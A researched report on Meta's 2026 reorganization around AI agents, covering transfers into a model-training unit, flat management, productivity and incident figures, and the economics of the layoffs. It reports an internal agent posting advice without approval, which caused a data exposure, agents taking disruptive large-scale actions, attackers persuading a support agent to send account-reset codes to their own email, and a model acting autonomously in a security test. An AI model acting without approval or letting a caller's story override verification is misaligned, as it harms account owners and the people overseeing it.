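Meta set up Applied AI Engineering in March 2026 under Maher Saba, a former Reality Labs vice-president who had been at the company for 12 years and reported to chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth. According to eWeek's *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models*, Saba's founding memo called the unit a "data engine" for Meta's models. He argued that good models need real-world data, feedback and "evals" (tests of what a model can do) as well as researchers and computing power. The unit was to work closely with Meta Superintelligence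 Labs, the division led by Alexandr Wang.

Reporters have written far less about daily life in the Agent Transformation Accelerator, which was meant to build agents, or Central Analytics, which was meant to measure productivity. Most of what is known about the transfers therefore comes from reporting on Applied AI Engineering.

A June report in *Wired* put that unit's size at about 6,500 people, a figure that The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* and many other outlets repeat. Meta has not published a number. The unit had only about 2,000 members on 20 May, but many of the 7,000 transferred employees probably had not yet moved. The 6,500 includes product managers, so the number of engineers is somewhat lower.

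If all 6,500 were among those 7,000, only 500 would be left for the other three units. More likely, some had joined between March and May and Gale did not count them. Tronco (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* that all 7,000 went to Applied AI Engineering, which conflicts with Gale's memo. The mid-June figure of 6,500 is plausible, though it comes from one outlet's reporting.

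### How Meta chose people

For most of Meta's history, engineers picked their own teams. Most of those reassigned to Applied AI Engineering found out from an unexpected email, according to The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, and their only alternative was to leave the company.

The timing made it even harder to refuse, because engineers who joined were safe from the May layoffs. An engineer who resigned rather than move would presumably have received no severance pay.

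It is much less clear how Meta picked individuals. The Pragmatic Engineer found that some teams lost their key engineers to the unit, so Meta does not seem to have used it mainly as a place for weak performers. According to TechSpot, Meta's human-resources department had built a tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", including hypothetical "10X Performers". No report connects the tool with the transfers, but if Meta did use it to decide who should stay, it missed some of the people their teams most needed.

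### The work

Puzzles and coding problems like those the unit's engineers wrote normally feed a method called reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones. Meta has not described its own procedure in detail, but a typical round goes like this:

1. An engineer writes a problem that the current model cannot reliably solve, together with a way to check the answer. The problem might be a calendar program that books meetings an hour late after the clocks change, with automatic tests that pass only if the model has repaired the fault.
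2. The model tries the problem many times, say 20.
3. If three attempts pass the tests, training makes the model more likely to work the way it did in those three. If all 20 fail, it has no success to learn from, and if all 20 pass, the problem was too easy to teach it much.
4. Engineers keep other problems out of the training data and use them as evals, because a model may simply have memorized the answers to problems it trained on.
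5. The evals show where the model still fails, and engineers write the next batch of problems about those weaknesses.

The Next Web lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the unit's tasks. In this method, people compare a model's answers and mark the better one, so it can work for tasks that have no automatic check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the unit was also to build AI tools with the data Meta collected by tracking its employees' computers.

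Each round makes the next one harder to prepare. Once a model can fix the calendar program, that problem has little further use, and somebody has to find a bug the improved model cannot fix. Eventually only skilled engineers can write such problems, or tell whether an attempt failed because of the model or because the test was badly written.

At an internal meeting in April, Zuckerberg gave a blunter reason for using his own staff, saying they had "significantly higher" intelligence than the contractors who could do the work, according to The Free Press Journal. Their experience was probably a better reason. Meta wanted agents that could work on its own software, which is large, old in places and full of interdependent parts. Its engineers already knew what went wrong in such systems, which equally intelligent contractors would have had to guess.

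The argument against the reassignments is cost. The State of AI points out that contractors at companies such as Scale AI do the same category of work for a fraction of an engineer's pay. Meta already owned 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, having bought the stake for $14.3 billion in 2025. Using its own engineers made sense only if the problems they wrote improved the models enough to justify their higher pay and the loss of their work on Meta's products.

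Meta told Reuters that data from the unit had helped train a model it released in July. Meta has not said how much the data improved the model, or whether contractors could have supplied most of the same data.

#### Why engineers called it rote

The work required skilled engineers, but it was repetitive. They finished a problem, handed it over and started another. One told *Wired* that they just had "tasks every week", and others called the work menial.

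According to Li Jia's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, people objected mainly to the change in their daily work and the abrupt way Meta had imposed it, rather than to the company's AI strategy. Engineers who had built features and released them to users now wrote test questions for a model, and one said they hardly spoke to anyone.

The change was especially sharp at Meta because of its earlier engineering culture. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) describes a culture that gave engineers a lot of freedom and judged them on their individual "impact", meaning measurable results. An engineer who speeds up Instagram can measure the improvement, while one who writes 40 coding problems can show that the model failed them but can't easily show how much those 40, among thousands of others, contributed to the finished model. The work therefore took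 away some of the evidence engineers had relied on for promotion, along with the part of the job many enjoyed.

### Pods and "builders"

While Applied AI Engineering was taking people out of existing teams, Project OT was changing how teams were structured. The new structure began as a small experiment in 2025, when product executive Ime Archibong set up five pods, each with two or three engineers and a designer. Most Meta teams planned six months at a time, but the pods were to build prototypes in four-week sprints, using AI tools. Archibong argued that AI had made it easier to try an idea, so a team could try more of them.

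Meta then tested pods on a larger scale, among about 1,000 Reality Labs employees who worked on developer tools. The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity* reports that these employees received the titles "AI Builder", "AI Pod Lead" and "AI Org Lead", and that engineers might take on design tasks. An internal guide, the "AI-Native Playbook", proposed similar changes more widely. Pods of three to five people would replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists, and engineers and designers would become "builders".

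The shared title reflects a bet that one builder with good AI tools could do the work of both a designer and an engineer. In a conventional team, a designer draws a new screen and an engineer writes the code for it, and one often has to wait for the other. Smaller teams also need less coordination, because 15 people form 105 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while four people form only six.

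But Archibong's pilot tested pods on exploring new ideas, where a failed prototype means the company has lost about a month. A team that keeps an existing service running has to know its old code and have somebody available when the service breaks. In a pod of four, one person on leave is a quarter of the team. Politis reports that engineering and research teams were among the units that had adopted pods by June, so Meta was using the structure well beyond the kind of work it had first tried it on.

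#### The "village"

Pods also changed who managed whom. Under what Meta called a "village approach", a senior leader would oversee 30 to 50 people without middle managers, and AI would help set priorities. Each pod's lead ran the daily work but had no formal authority over the other members.

A village of 40 people has one manager and might contain ten pods of four, each with a pod lead. In the older structure, the same 40 people would have made up two to four teams, typically each with its own manager.

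One pod lead wrote internally that pod leads would get no manager training and were "not getting access to ratings & manager tools", TechSpot reports. So they had no formal say in rating the employees whose work they saw every day. Those ratings fell to managers who were each responsible for dozens of people.

### Fifty people to a manager

Applied AI Engineering had a span of about 50 people per manager from the start. *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026) reported it in March, when the unit was just forming. The table shows how many managers 6,500 people need at different spans. The last column assumes that a manager has ten hours a week for one-on-one conversations.

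| People per manager | Where the figure comes from | Managers needed for 6,500 people | Minutes per person each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Applied AI Engineering | 130 | 12 |
| 25 | Usual upper limit, according to Zillman | 260 | 24 |
| 20 | Cap that Meta proposed in June | 325 | 30 |
| 12.1 | US average in 2025, according to Gallup | about 537 | about 50 |
| 10 | Illustration | 650 | 60 |
| 7 | Size that André Spicer says research supports | about 929 | about 86 |

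Meta would have needed 650 managers for the unit if each had managed ten people. With 50 people per manager, it needed 130 and could have the other 520, or 8% of the unit, work on problems for the models. But a manager who could give each of ten engineers an hour a week can give each of 50 only 12 minutes.

Spicer, who studies organizations and heads Bayes Business School in London, told Zillman that the arrangement was "going to end in tragedy". He expected managers to burn out and junior staff to go unnoticed. Many of the people in between would lack direction, because the loudest employees and the problem cases would take up their manager's limited attention. Groups that size also tend to develop informal hierarchies, in which influence depends on who happens to take charge.

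Three months later, the complaints from inside the unit were close to what Spicer had predicted. According to Li, employees said they lacked support, saw no clear route to promotion and were rarely noticed by senior people. A manager normally helps with all three by sorting out problems, finding people suitable work and arguing for their promotion. To argue for someone's promotion, the manager has to know in some detail what that person has done.

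Spicer conceded that flat structures, in which each manager has many reports, suit software engineering better than most work because engineers coordinate with their peers and share professional standards. He also thought AI might take over some of the task allocation and counseling that middle managers do. The work in Applied AI Engineering arguably needed even less coordination than most software engineering, since one engineer can write a coding problem without waiting for another.

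That covers only one part of a manager's job, organizing work. Meta had moved thousands of people into the unit against their will to do unfamiliar work that many saw as a step down. They were more likely than most engineers to want to talk to someone about their careers, but had less opportunity to do so than almost anyone else at the company.

Staff also worried about what might replace close supervision by managers. Meta told Reuters that people, not AI, made decisions about performance and promotion. That statement doesn't establish how much those people know about the employees they rate. A manager rating 50 people will probably have to rely more on dashboards and written summaries than one rating ten. The lawsuit over the May layoffs depends on a similar distinction between who makes a decision and what information they base it on.

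### What the old teams lost

Estimates of how many engineers left Meta's existing teams vary, even from the same person. According to The Next Web, Orosz estimated in June that 30–50% of engineers on core product, infrastructure and security teams had been reassigned to AI training. By September, his estimate was 20–30% for infrastructure and product teams.

The lower range fits better with the other evidence. Orosz also estimated that one in five or six Meta engineers, or 17–20%, was labeling data full time. Core teams may well have lost more than the average, but they could have lost half their engineers only if other teams lost very few. Reuters saw internal figures showing that some engineering units had shrunk by up to 30% by the end of May, including layoffs. The 30–50% range may describe the worst-hit teams.

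A team of 20 engineers that lost 10% to layoffs and another 20–30% to transfers would have 12 to 14 left. If the workload stayed the same, each would have 43% to 67% more work. AI tools could do some of the extra work, as Project OT's planners had assumed they would.

They are less useful for replacing the specialist knowledge that key engineers took with them, such as why a piece of code contains an odd exception or which other services will fail if someone removes it.

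Meta was more exposed to this kind of loss than most large technology companies. In his June article, Orosz quotes his 2022 study of Meta's engineering culture, in which he found "shockingly little" automated testing and documentation, and very few comments in the code. A company can work that way for years if the people who wrote the code are nearby to answer questions. When they leave the team, their successors and any AI agents have to work out the answers from the code itself.

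The transferred engineers were still at Meta, so former colleagues could in principle message them with questions, but the engineers would have to keep helping with their old jobs while doing demanding new ones. Security also lost people, and The Next Web links those losses to Meta's slow response when attackers took over Instagram accounts at the end of May.

### What became of the remedies

The simplest remedies had the least to do with the work itself. Mediaite's *Meta Employee Hijacks Livestreamed Meeting and Rants About Top Exec* reports that Meta offered to return assigned desks to many employees, though not all. Tech Brew also lists better "microkitchens" (office snack areas) and larger travel budgets. Politis reports that executives had improved office perks by August, but does not say how many people had their own desks again.

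The hackathon was less welcome. The Next Web reported in June that employees openly hated the idea. People who spent their days writing problems for an AI model may not have wanted to spend more time building things with one. Zuckerberg had planned the hackathon for July, but no report of how it went has surfaced.

#### Leaving the unit

Meta went further on new roles than Zuckerberg had in his memo. In late June, it told employees in Applied AI Engineering that they could choose whether to stay, according to The State of AI, which cited *Business Insider*. This was a substantial reversal, because people had joined the unit under threat of losing their jobs. A spokesperson said the change gave people more flexibility.

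However, the right to leave was less useful because Meta had closed about 6,000 vacancies in the spring, leaving fewer openings than usual. Engineers whose old teams wanted them back were in the best position, and Reuters found in August that Meta had let some of them return. This is the best evidence that Zuckerberg meant what he wrote in June about moving people back. Nobody has reported how many returned, and it could be a few dozen or more than a thousand.

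The returns also put Meta's two aims in conflict. The engineers their old teams missed most were probably also among the best at writing hard problems for the models, so each one who went back helped a product team but weakened the data engine.

#### Finding more managers

To go from 50 people per manager to 20 in a unit of 6,500, Meta would need 195 more managers, or fewer if many engineers had left by then. Tronco wrote on 12 September that Meta had begun asking individual contributors in the unit whether they would voluntarily become managers again. He cited a *Business Insider* report based on four people familiar with the matter. Meta did not immediately respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment.

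Some of these people had been managers before Meta made them individual contributors. Meta had also done this in 2023, when it asked many managers and directors to give up their teams or leave. Former managers would need little training, so giving them teams again is the quickest way to reduce the number of people reporting to each manager.

They also had reasons to say no. Meta had laid off many managers in May, and Zuckerberg had spent the year praising flatter teams. Anyone who took a management post in September had to trust that Meta would not remove it in the next reorganization. The reports do not include the number of people who accepted or the average span by then, so it is unclear whether Meta has met its cap.

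The September request also covered only Applied AI Engineering. In the units that had adopted the village approach, each leader was supposed to have 30 to 50 people, which would exceed a cap of 20. Meta could meet the cap by giving each village two or three formal managers, or by giving pod leads the authority they lacked, but either step would restore some of the middle management that the playbook was meant to remove. No reports have surfaced of Meta doing either.

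## What AI agents added to Meta's output

Meta planned its smaller teams on the assumption that people working with AI agents would get far more done. If a team of ten shrinks to four, as in the most drastic Project OT scenarios, each of the four has to do 150% more to match the team's earlier output. Meta's internal figures from the first half of 2026 suggest gains, but the gains that reached users were much smaller than 150%.

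### The expectations of early 2026

Zuckerberg told investors on 28 January, the month of the Hawaii retreat, that Meta was "starting to see agents really work" and that a single very talented person was now finishing projects that used to need big teams (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2026).

Chief financial officer Susan Li said output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025, mostly because of agentic coding, in which an engineer describes a task and an agent writes the code. "Power users" of the coding tools had increased their output by 80% in a year. Li expected the growth to accelerate over the next half-year.

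She did not define "output". If Meta counted code changes, the measure would rise because agents write code quickly, even if nobody needed the changes. The 80% is a poor guide to what other engineers could achieve, since the heaviest users may have been those whose work suited the tools best. The 30% average includes these heavy users, so everyone else presumably gained less than 30%.

Zuckerberg later told staff that executives had been "super optimistic" in January and February about tools like Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. By Li's account, the use of agentic coding at Meta had jumped only in the last quarter of 2025, so executives had some reason for optimism but were planning a year-long reorganization based on a few months of evidence.

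### Code changes and features

Reuters published four figures from Meta's internal data in August. According to *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026), the two figures on code come from an early June post by Bosworth, the chief technology officer. The Next Web reports that Meta declined to comment on the data.

| Measure | Change from a year earlier | Level if the previous year was 100 |
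|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | 320 |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% | 136 |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | 140 |
| Time employees spent resolving them | +70% | 170 |

The ratio of 136 to 320 does not necessarily mean that each code change had become less than half as likely to produce something for users, though some coverage comes close to that conclusion. The Next Web describes the agents as producing "volume rather than value". In *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, Tina (2026) calls most of the new code noise.

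The figures do not support that conclusion, because the two counts probably cover different work. Tina describes the 220% as applying to the platforms and infrastructure that Meta's employees use every day. A fix to an internal dashboard adds to that count but would never become an Instagram feature. Some of the internal work may also help product teams later, for example if a better testing system lets them release features faster the following year. Or much of it may have been useless, and the two growth rates are not enough to tell.

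A redesigned button and a new messaging product may each count as one feature, so 36% more features could give users much more or much less than 36% more value. If agents mainly made small improvements easier to make, the feature count would rise faster than the value.

Taken at face value, 36% is still a large increase for a company of Meta's size. Meta's headcount grew 6% during 2025. If the number of engineers grew at about the same rate, the increase per engineer was around 28% (1.36 / 1.06), close to the 30% Li reported in January. The two figures cover partly overlapping periods and may measure different things, so the match could be a coincidence. But Bosworth's figure shows no sign of the acceleration Li had forecast.

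#### How small a team the gains would support

The table converts the gain on each measure into a team size. If each person produces 36% more, for example, about 7.4 people (10 / 1.36) can do the work of ten. The table treats every rise as a gain per person, which slightly overstates the gain for Bosworth's two totals because Meta had more staff than a year earlier.

| Measure | Rise | People needed to do the work of ten | Cut it would support |
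|---|---|---|---|
| Output per engineer, reported in January | 30% | 7.7 | 23% |
| Changes that reached users | 36% | 7.4 | 26% |
| Output of power users | 80% | 5.6 | 44% |
| *Needed for the most drastic scenario* | *150%* | *4.0* | *60%* |
| Code changes to internal platforms | 220% | 3.1 | 69% |

Only the number of internal code changes would support cutting a team by 60%, and that measure is the furthest from anything users of Meta's products receive. Even a team made up entirely of power users of AI agents could not have shrunk that much.

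The May layoffs look much more defensible on these numbers. A team that loses 10% of its people needs the rest to do about 11% more, which is well within the reported gains. Adding the transfers brings the company-wide reduction to 19%, which requires about 23% more from everyone else, just within those gains. But the reductions were uneven, and the teams that shrank by 30–40% needed larger gains than the average engineer was getting from the tools.

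#### Why more code did not bring as many features

Much of the work on a feature is design, review, testing and approval rather than coding. Suppose a feature takes an engineer ten working days, four for coding and six for the rest. If agents make the coding 3.2 times as fast, it takes 1.25 days and the whole feature takes 7.25. The team can then release 38% more features in the same time, which is almost exactly the increase Meta saw.

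Meta has not published how its engineers divide their time, so the four days are only an illustration. But as in this example, a real threefold increase in code could still produce only about a third more features. Even if coding took no time, the feature would still need six days, and the team could release at most 67% more. To reach the 150% increase that the 60% scenarios required, agents would also have to take over much of the reviewing, testing and deciding, where a mistake is more likely to reach users.

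*Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* describes the agents as failing to deliver "hoped-for productivity gains", which is more accurate than saying they did not work. They appear to have worked about as well in June as in January, but the plan depended on their getting much better in between.

### Incidents

Major incidents, which include service disruptions and possible data leaks, rose 40%, while the time employees spent on them rose 70%. Employees therefore spent about 21% more time on the average incident (1.70 / 1.40). Tina gives the increase in time as up to 70%, which would make 21% the upper limit.

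Incidents grew much more slowly than internal code changes and at almost the same rate as new features. Incidents per user-facing change rose only about 3% (140 / 136), so the figures do not establish that the average change had become riskier. However, users and engineers still had to deal with 40% more incidents, and a service that breaks more often is worse even if it also gets new features more often.

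The effect of the extra repairs on output depends on how much time engineers previously spent on incidents. An engineer who used to spend two hours a week on them would now spend 3.4, a small loss next to a 30% gain in output. Someone on an infrastructure team who used to spend ten hours would now spend 17, and the extra seven hours could offset more than half of the gain in a 40-hour week. Meta hasn't published how much time either group previously spent on incidents.

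#### How far agents were responsible

Agents caused some of the trouble. In an April post quoted by The Next Web, an employee or team at Meta warned that unchecked agents were performing "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". A person who misunderstands a cleanup task might delete a few files before noticing, but an agent with broad access can repeat the same mistake across thousands of files within seconds.

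One incident in March is documented in more detail. Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, reported for The Information that an agent had acted without approval, and that sensitive company and user data had become visible to employees who were not authorized to see it. Futurism's *Panic Stations* gives the sequence:

1. An employee asked an agent for help with a question on an internal forum.
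2. The agent posted its answer there without the employee's approval.
3. A second employee followed the advice, which was wrong.
4. For almost two hours, engineers had access to data they should not have been able to see.

Meta classified the incident as a "SEV1", the second-highest level on its scale. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and stressed that the agent itself had made no technical changes. It is true that a person made the changes, but that is not very reassuring, because Project OT relied on small groups of people to supervise agents, and in this case the person between the agent and the system passed the error on.

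Tina presents the agents' disruptive actions as the cause of the 40% increase. The Next Web reports both without claiming that one caused the other, which is the safer reading because Meta was changing several other things at once. The transfers had taken experts away from infrastructure and product teams, which would make any incident slower to resolve. That makes the transfers a plausible cause of part of the 21%.

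The smaller teams may have contributed too. The Pragmatic Engineer estimates that a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns responding to alerts at any hour, needs at least six engineers, so a pod of three to five is too small to run one.

The layoffs probably explain less. If the incident figures cover roughly the same period as Bosworth's post, nearly all of that period came before 20 May. But Reuters published the figures in late August, so they may include some of the summer, when about 8,000 fewer people were at work. Separating these causes would require a breakdown of incidents by team and by whether an agent or a person made the faulty change. Meta has such records for individual cases but has released no totals.

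Orosz writes that in the early 2020s Meta had moved from "move fast and break things" to moving fast with stable infrastructure. By that standard, an increase in both features and breakdowns was a step back toward the old way of working.

### The breach through the support tool

In the best-known failure, attackers used Meta's new AI customer support agent around the beginning of June to get into high-profile Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House page.

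The attackers needed very little technical skill. According to Tina, once the system had judged that a request came from a normal location, they told the support agent that someone had stolen their account and asked it to send the verification code to an email address they controlled. With the code, they could reset the password and lock out the real owner. The Pragmatic Engineer calls this a "zero auth password reset", meaning the agent changed who controlled an account without checking who was asking.

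A verification code verifies an account's owner only if it goes to an address or phone number the owner registered earlier, because anyone can read a code sent to an address they have just supplied. The support tool let a customer's story override that rule, so an attacker could get around it with a plausible story. Fraudsters have long tricked human support staff in the same way, but a story that works on an AI agent once will probably work again in the next conversation, and the agent can hold many conversations at the same time.

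Meta could have prevented the breach without a more intelligent agent, though one might have been harder to fool. The software around the agent could have blocked codes from going to new addresses, whatever the agent requested. The failure was mainly one of permissions and testing. It is weak evidence about whether coding agents made engineers more productive, which was the bet behind the smaller teams.

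The flaw is better evidence about the speed of the overhaul. Meta gave an agent the power to hand over accounts, and apparently either nobody had tried the obvious attack or nobody who could delay the launch had taken it seriously. By then, security teams had lost people to AI training work. No published account establishes that the reassigned engineers would have caught the flaw, but reviewing new tools for such flaws is part of a security team's job.

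### The town hall of 2 July

At an internal meeting on Thursday 2 July, Zuckerberg acknowledged that agents were progressing slowly. Reuters heard a recording, and Paul and Rozen's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* gives the fullest account.

Zuckerberg said that the "trajectory of the agentic development" over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", and that Meta's bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". He said the reorganization had not been as "clean" as it could have been, and that executives had miscalculated the timing of the changes. He said they had hurried because, when they began planning in January and February, Meta's "top people" told him they worried that the company would not adapt fast enough.

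Zuckerberg expected Meta to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months. At the same meeting, Bosworth said that Meta, which had paused its recording of employees' computer activity, would resume it only for those who opted in. A spokesperson declined to comment.

Zuckerberg said that progress on agents had not sped up as expected, a narrower claim than many headlines suggested. He did not say that agents had stopped improving or were useless. His remark fits Bosworth's figures, which show a sizeable gain over a year, but contradicts the forecast Li gave investors in January for the same half-year. The phrase "agentic development" is ambiguous. Paul and Rozen took it to mean the progress of AI agents as a technology, while The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected* links the disappointment to Meta's own products.

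#### Compared with the June memo

In his June memo, Zuckerberg admitted to mistakes without listing them and blamed the complexity of the changes. Three weeks later he named two mistakes, the timing of the reorganization and the way Meta had carried it out. He also blamed a wrong forecast about technology, which does not appear in the reported passages of the memo. IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* describes the memo as an admission of missteps in Meta's AI transition, but nothing Reuters quoted from it was about how well the agents worked.

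The July explanation clarifies the one specific error Zuckerberg had conceded in June, that some teams might be too small. Executives had sized the teams for agents they expected to have by the summer. The agents took longer than expected, which left the teams short of people.

In the memo, Zuckerberg had written that the world was changing in ways outside Meta's control. At the town hall, he instead attributed the miscalculation to the executives, although he still described it as collective and said that others had urged speed.

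Calling the mistake one of timing implies that small teams are still the right goal and that Meta needs to wait for better agents. An executive who thought the plan itself was wrong would have said something different, such as that teams need experienced people however good the agents become. Paul and Rozen similarly wrote that Meta's leaders were moderating some changes "without fundamentally changing course". By then Zuckerberg had already called off the November cuts, postponing or dropping the part of the plan that depended most on his forecast.

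### Later evidence

Zuckerberg's forecast of three to six months from 2 July runs from 2 October 2026 to 2 January 2027. It is hard to test because, as The Next Web points out, he did not say which products or teams would benefit. He also spoke of AI investments in general, which include the models that choose ads, so a good quarter for advertising could count as success even if agents had not helped Meta's engineers.

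He was more upbeat with investors four weeks later. On the 29 July earnings call, he said AI was already accelerating every major part of the core business and helping teams "ship faster" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). He cited Instagram Instants and two new standalone apps: Forum, for Facebook's groups, and Seller, for its marketplace. He expected releasing new apps to become much easier.

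The statements to staff and to investors can both be true, since the gains Zuckerberg described to investors came largely from better recommendations and ads. The three new apps are weak evidence that agents added to Meta's output, because Meta has released standalone apps for years and he did not say how many people built these or how long they took.

Li gave a more concrete example. Meta was using "ranking agents" to judge the quality of content, spot trends and test changes to the systems that rank posts, and the number of launches they produced had grown during the half-year. Agents are well suited to this task because they can propose a change to the ranking, try it on a small share of users and quickly measure whether those users spend more time in the app. Li did not say how many launches there had been, and her prepared remarks did not update the 30% and 80% she had reported in January.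 The remarks did list the cost of outside AI services, which must be subtracted from whatever the agents save, among the main reasons Meta's expenses had grown.

In August Bosworth told employees to stop asking for time off because of AI productivity gains, according to The Next Web. If agents had clearly freed a day a week, the dispute would have been about who should benefit. But major incidents were up 40%, so the agents may have saved little time overall.

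The same month, a Meta spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of the company's models had shown unexpected autonomous behavior in a cybersecurity test, similar to earlier cases at other AI developers. The test was internal and had no reported effect on customers. Meta was still investigating, so the case supports only the modest conclusion that people would still need to check better agents.

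#### Agents outside Meta

AI agents in general were still improving despite the slow gains at Meta. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and it has been doubling roughly every four months.

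At that rate, time horizons would have roughly doubled during the four months that disappointed Zuckerberg. He may have expected even faster progress, but the main reason for his disappointment is probably that METR's tests differ from work at Meta. METR's tasks have clear goals, and a program can check many of the answers. At Meta, an agent has to work in old code with little documentation and few automated tests, and somebody has to decide whether the result should go to billions of users. If a model completes a long task only half the time, an engineer has to check each result to find out whether it succeeded.

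Meta also had access to other companies' models. Its executives had been counting on Claude Code, and its growing bill for outside AI services suggests that employees were using outside models heavily. So its slower progress is better evidence about how hard it is to reorganize around agents than about the agents' limits.

METR's results also make Zuckerberg's forecast for the autumn more plausible than it looked in July. If the doubling rate held, the agents available in early December could handle tasks about three times as long as those available when Bosworth wrote his post. But better agents would not by themselves shorten the time a feature spends in review and approval. Repeating Bosworth's two counts for the last quarter of 2026, together with the incident figures, would show whether Meta had learned to use better agents to produce more features without more breakdowns.

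## What the cuts saved and what Meta spends on AI

Janelle Gale gave employees a financial reason for the layoffs when she announced them on 23 April. Business Today's *Letting go of meaningful contributors* (2026) reproduces her memo, which never uses the term "AI". She wrote that the cuts would help Meta run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making". She called this "not an easy tradeoff", but did not name the investments or say how much the company expected to save.

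Six days later, chief financial officer Susan Li was more open with investors. She said a leaner company would move faster and help offset its heavy spending on infrastructure (Meta, 2026). Zuckerberg told staff much the same on 30 April, describing computing and people as Meta's two major costs.

Meta used the "offset" wording again on 20 May. Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees* attributes the wording to Zuckerberg's memo to all staff, but the memo's full text doesn't contain it. It more likely comes from the email to laid-off employees.

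### Capital expenditure

Meta's capital expenditure, or spending on assets that last for years, was $72.2 billion in 2025. Most of it went to data centers, chips and networks. Meta then raised its forecast for 2026 three times.

| Date of forecast | Forecast for 2026 | Midpoint compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $115–135 billion | +73% |
| 29 April | $125–145 billion | +87% |
| 29 July | $130–145 billion | +90% |
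| 21 October | $135–145 billion | +94% |

The April increase came after Meta announced the layoffs but before it carried them out. Zuckerberg told investors that most of it was due to higher component prices, particularly for memory. Much of the extra $10 billion therefore bought no additional computing power.

Li added that Meta had "continued to underestimate our compute needs" (Fortune, 2026). She said that if Meta had built too much, it could bring capacity online more slowly or spend less in later years. But cloud deals and equipment purchases had raised its contractual commitments by $107 billion that quarter, which limits how quickly it could cut back.

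Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It would have to spend about $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third, to reach the bottom of the October forecast.

### The results for 2026

Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier. Operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion, mainly because of a legal settlement. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement, which Meta reached in August with US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health.

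The table compares the first three quarters. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure.

| Billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 56.3 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Operating income | 22.9 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Operating income without the legal and severance charges Meta singled out | 22.9 | 22.4 | 22.9 |
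| Capital expenditure | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Meta's operations generated between $31.9 billion and $32.8 billion in cash each quarter. Free cash flow turned negative because capital expenditure rose by $15 billion between the first quarter and the third.

Without the special charges, operating income barely changed, because other costs rose about as much as quarterly revenue, which grew by more than $8 billion. In July Meta still expected operating income to be higher in 2026 than in 2025. That would require about $28.6 billion in the fourth quarter, more than it has earned in any quarter this year.

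### An estimate of the saving

Severance for the May layoffs cost $1.18 billion, or about $147,500 for each of the 8,000 people. That fits the terms in Gale's memo, under which a US employee with five years at Meta and a salary of $200,000 would get $100,000 plus health insurance.

The yearly saving depends on the average cost of an employee, and Meta's quarterly results include only part of that cost. In 2025 the company recorded $20.4 billion of stock-based pay, or about $259,000 for each of its 78,865 employees. Assuming that salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes add $240,000, the total is roughly $500,000 per person, and cutting 8,000 jobs would save about $4.0 billion a year.

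The $240,000 is a guess, so the table includes other totals. The last column uses $140 billion, the midpoint of the October forecast.

| Assumed yearly cost per employee | Saving from 8,000 jobs | Share of 2026 capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| $260,000 (stock-based pay alone) | $2.1 billion | 1.5% |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.3% |
| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | 2.9% |
| $600,000 | $4.8 billion | 3.4% |

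The average for the people Meta laid off could be lower than $500,000, because a few very highly paid AI researchers raise the company-wide figure. It could also be higher, since many of those who left were managers and software engineers. Neither possibility changes the conclusion much. Savings of $4.0 billion would cover ten to eleven days of Meta's 2026 capital expenditure.

Adding the 6,000 vacancies that Meta closed would raise the figure to $7.0 billion, or 5% of capital expenditure, but closing empty posts only avoided future costs.

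The saving in 2026 is much smaller. If everyone left the payroll on 22 July, the first termination date in Washington state, Meta would save about $1.8 billion by the end of December. Severance would reduce that to $0.6 billion.

No layoff could have paid for the increase in capital expenditure, which is about $68 billion at the midpoint. At $500,000 each, all 78,865 employees Meta had at the end of 2025 would have cost $39 billion.

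Suspending share buybacks freed more than six times as much money in a year as the layoffs would. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. It also raised $24.9 billion by issuing long-term debt in the second quarter. In October it announced a new class of non-voting stock for January 2027, partly to fund investment.

#### Cash and profit

The percentages above compare cash amounts. The effect on profit is different because a company deducts an employee's pay from profit in the year the person works, but spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it. The amount deducted each year for equipment is called depreciation.

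If Meta saves $4.0 billion in pay and spends it on servers that last five years, its cash position is unchanged. Its first-year profit rises by $3.2 billion, because pay expense falls by $4.0 billion while depreciation rises by only $0.8 billion. A year of saved pay would offset a year's depreciation on $20 billion of servers.

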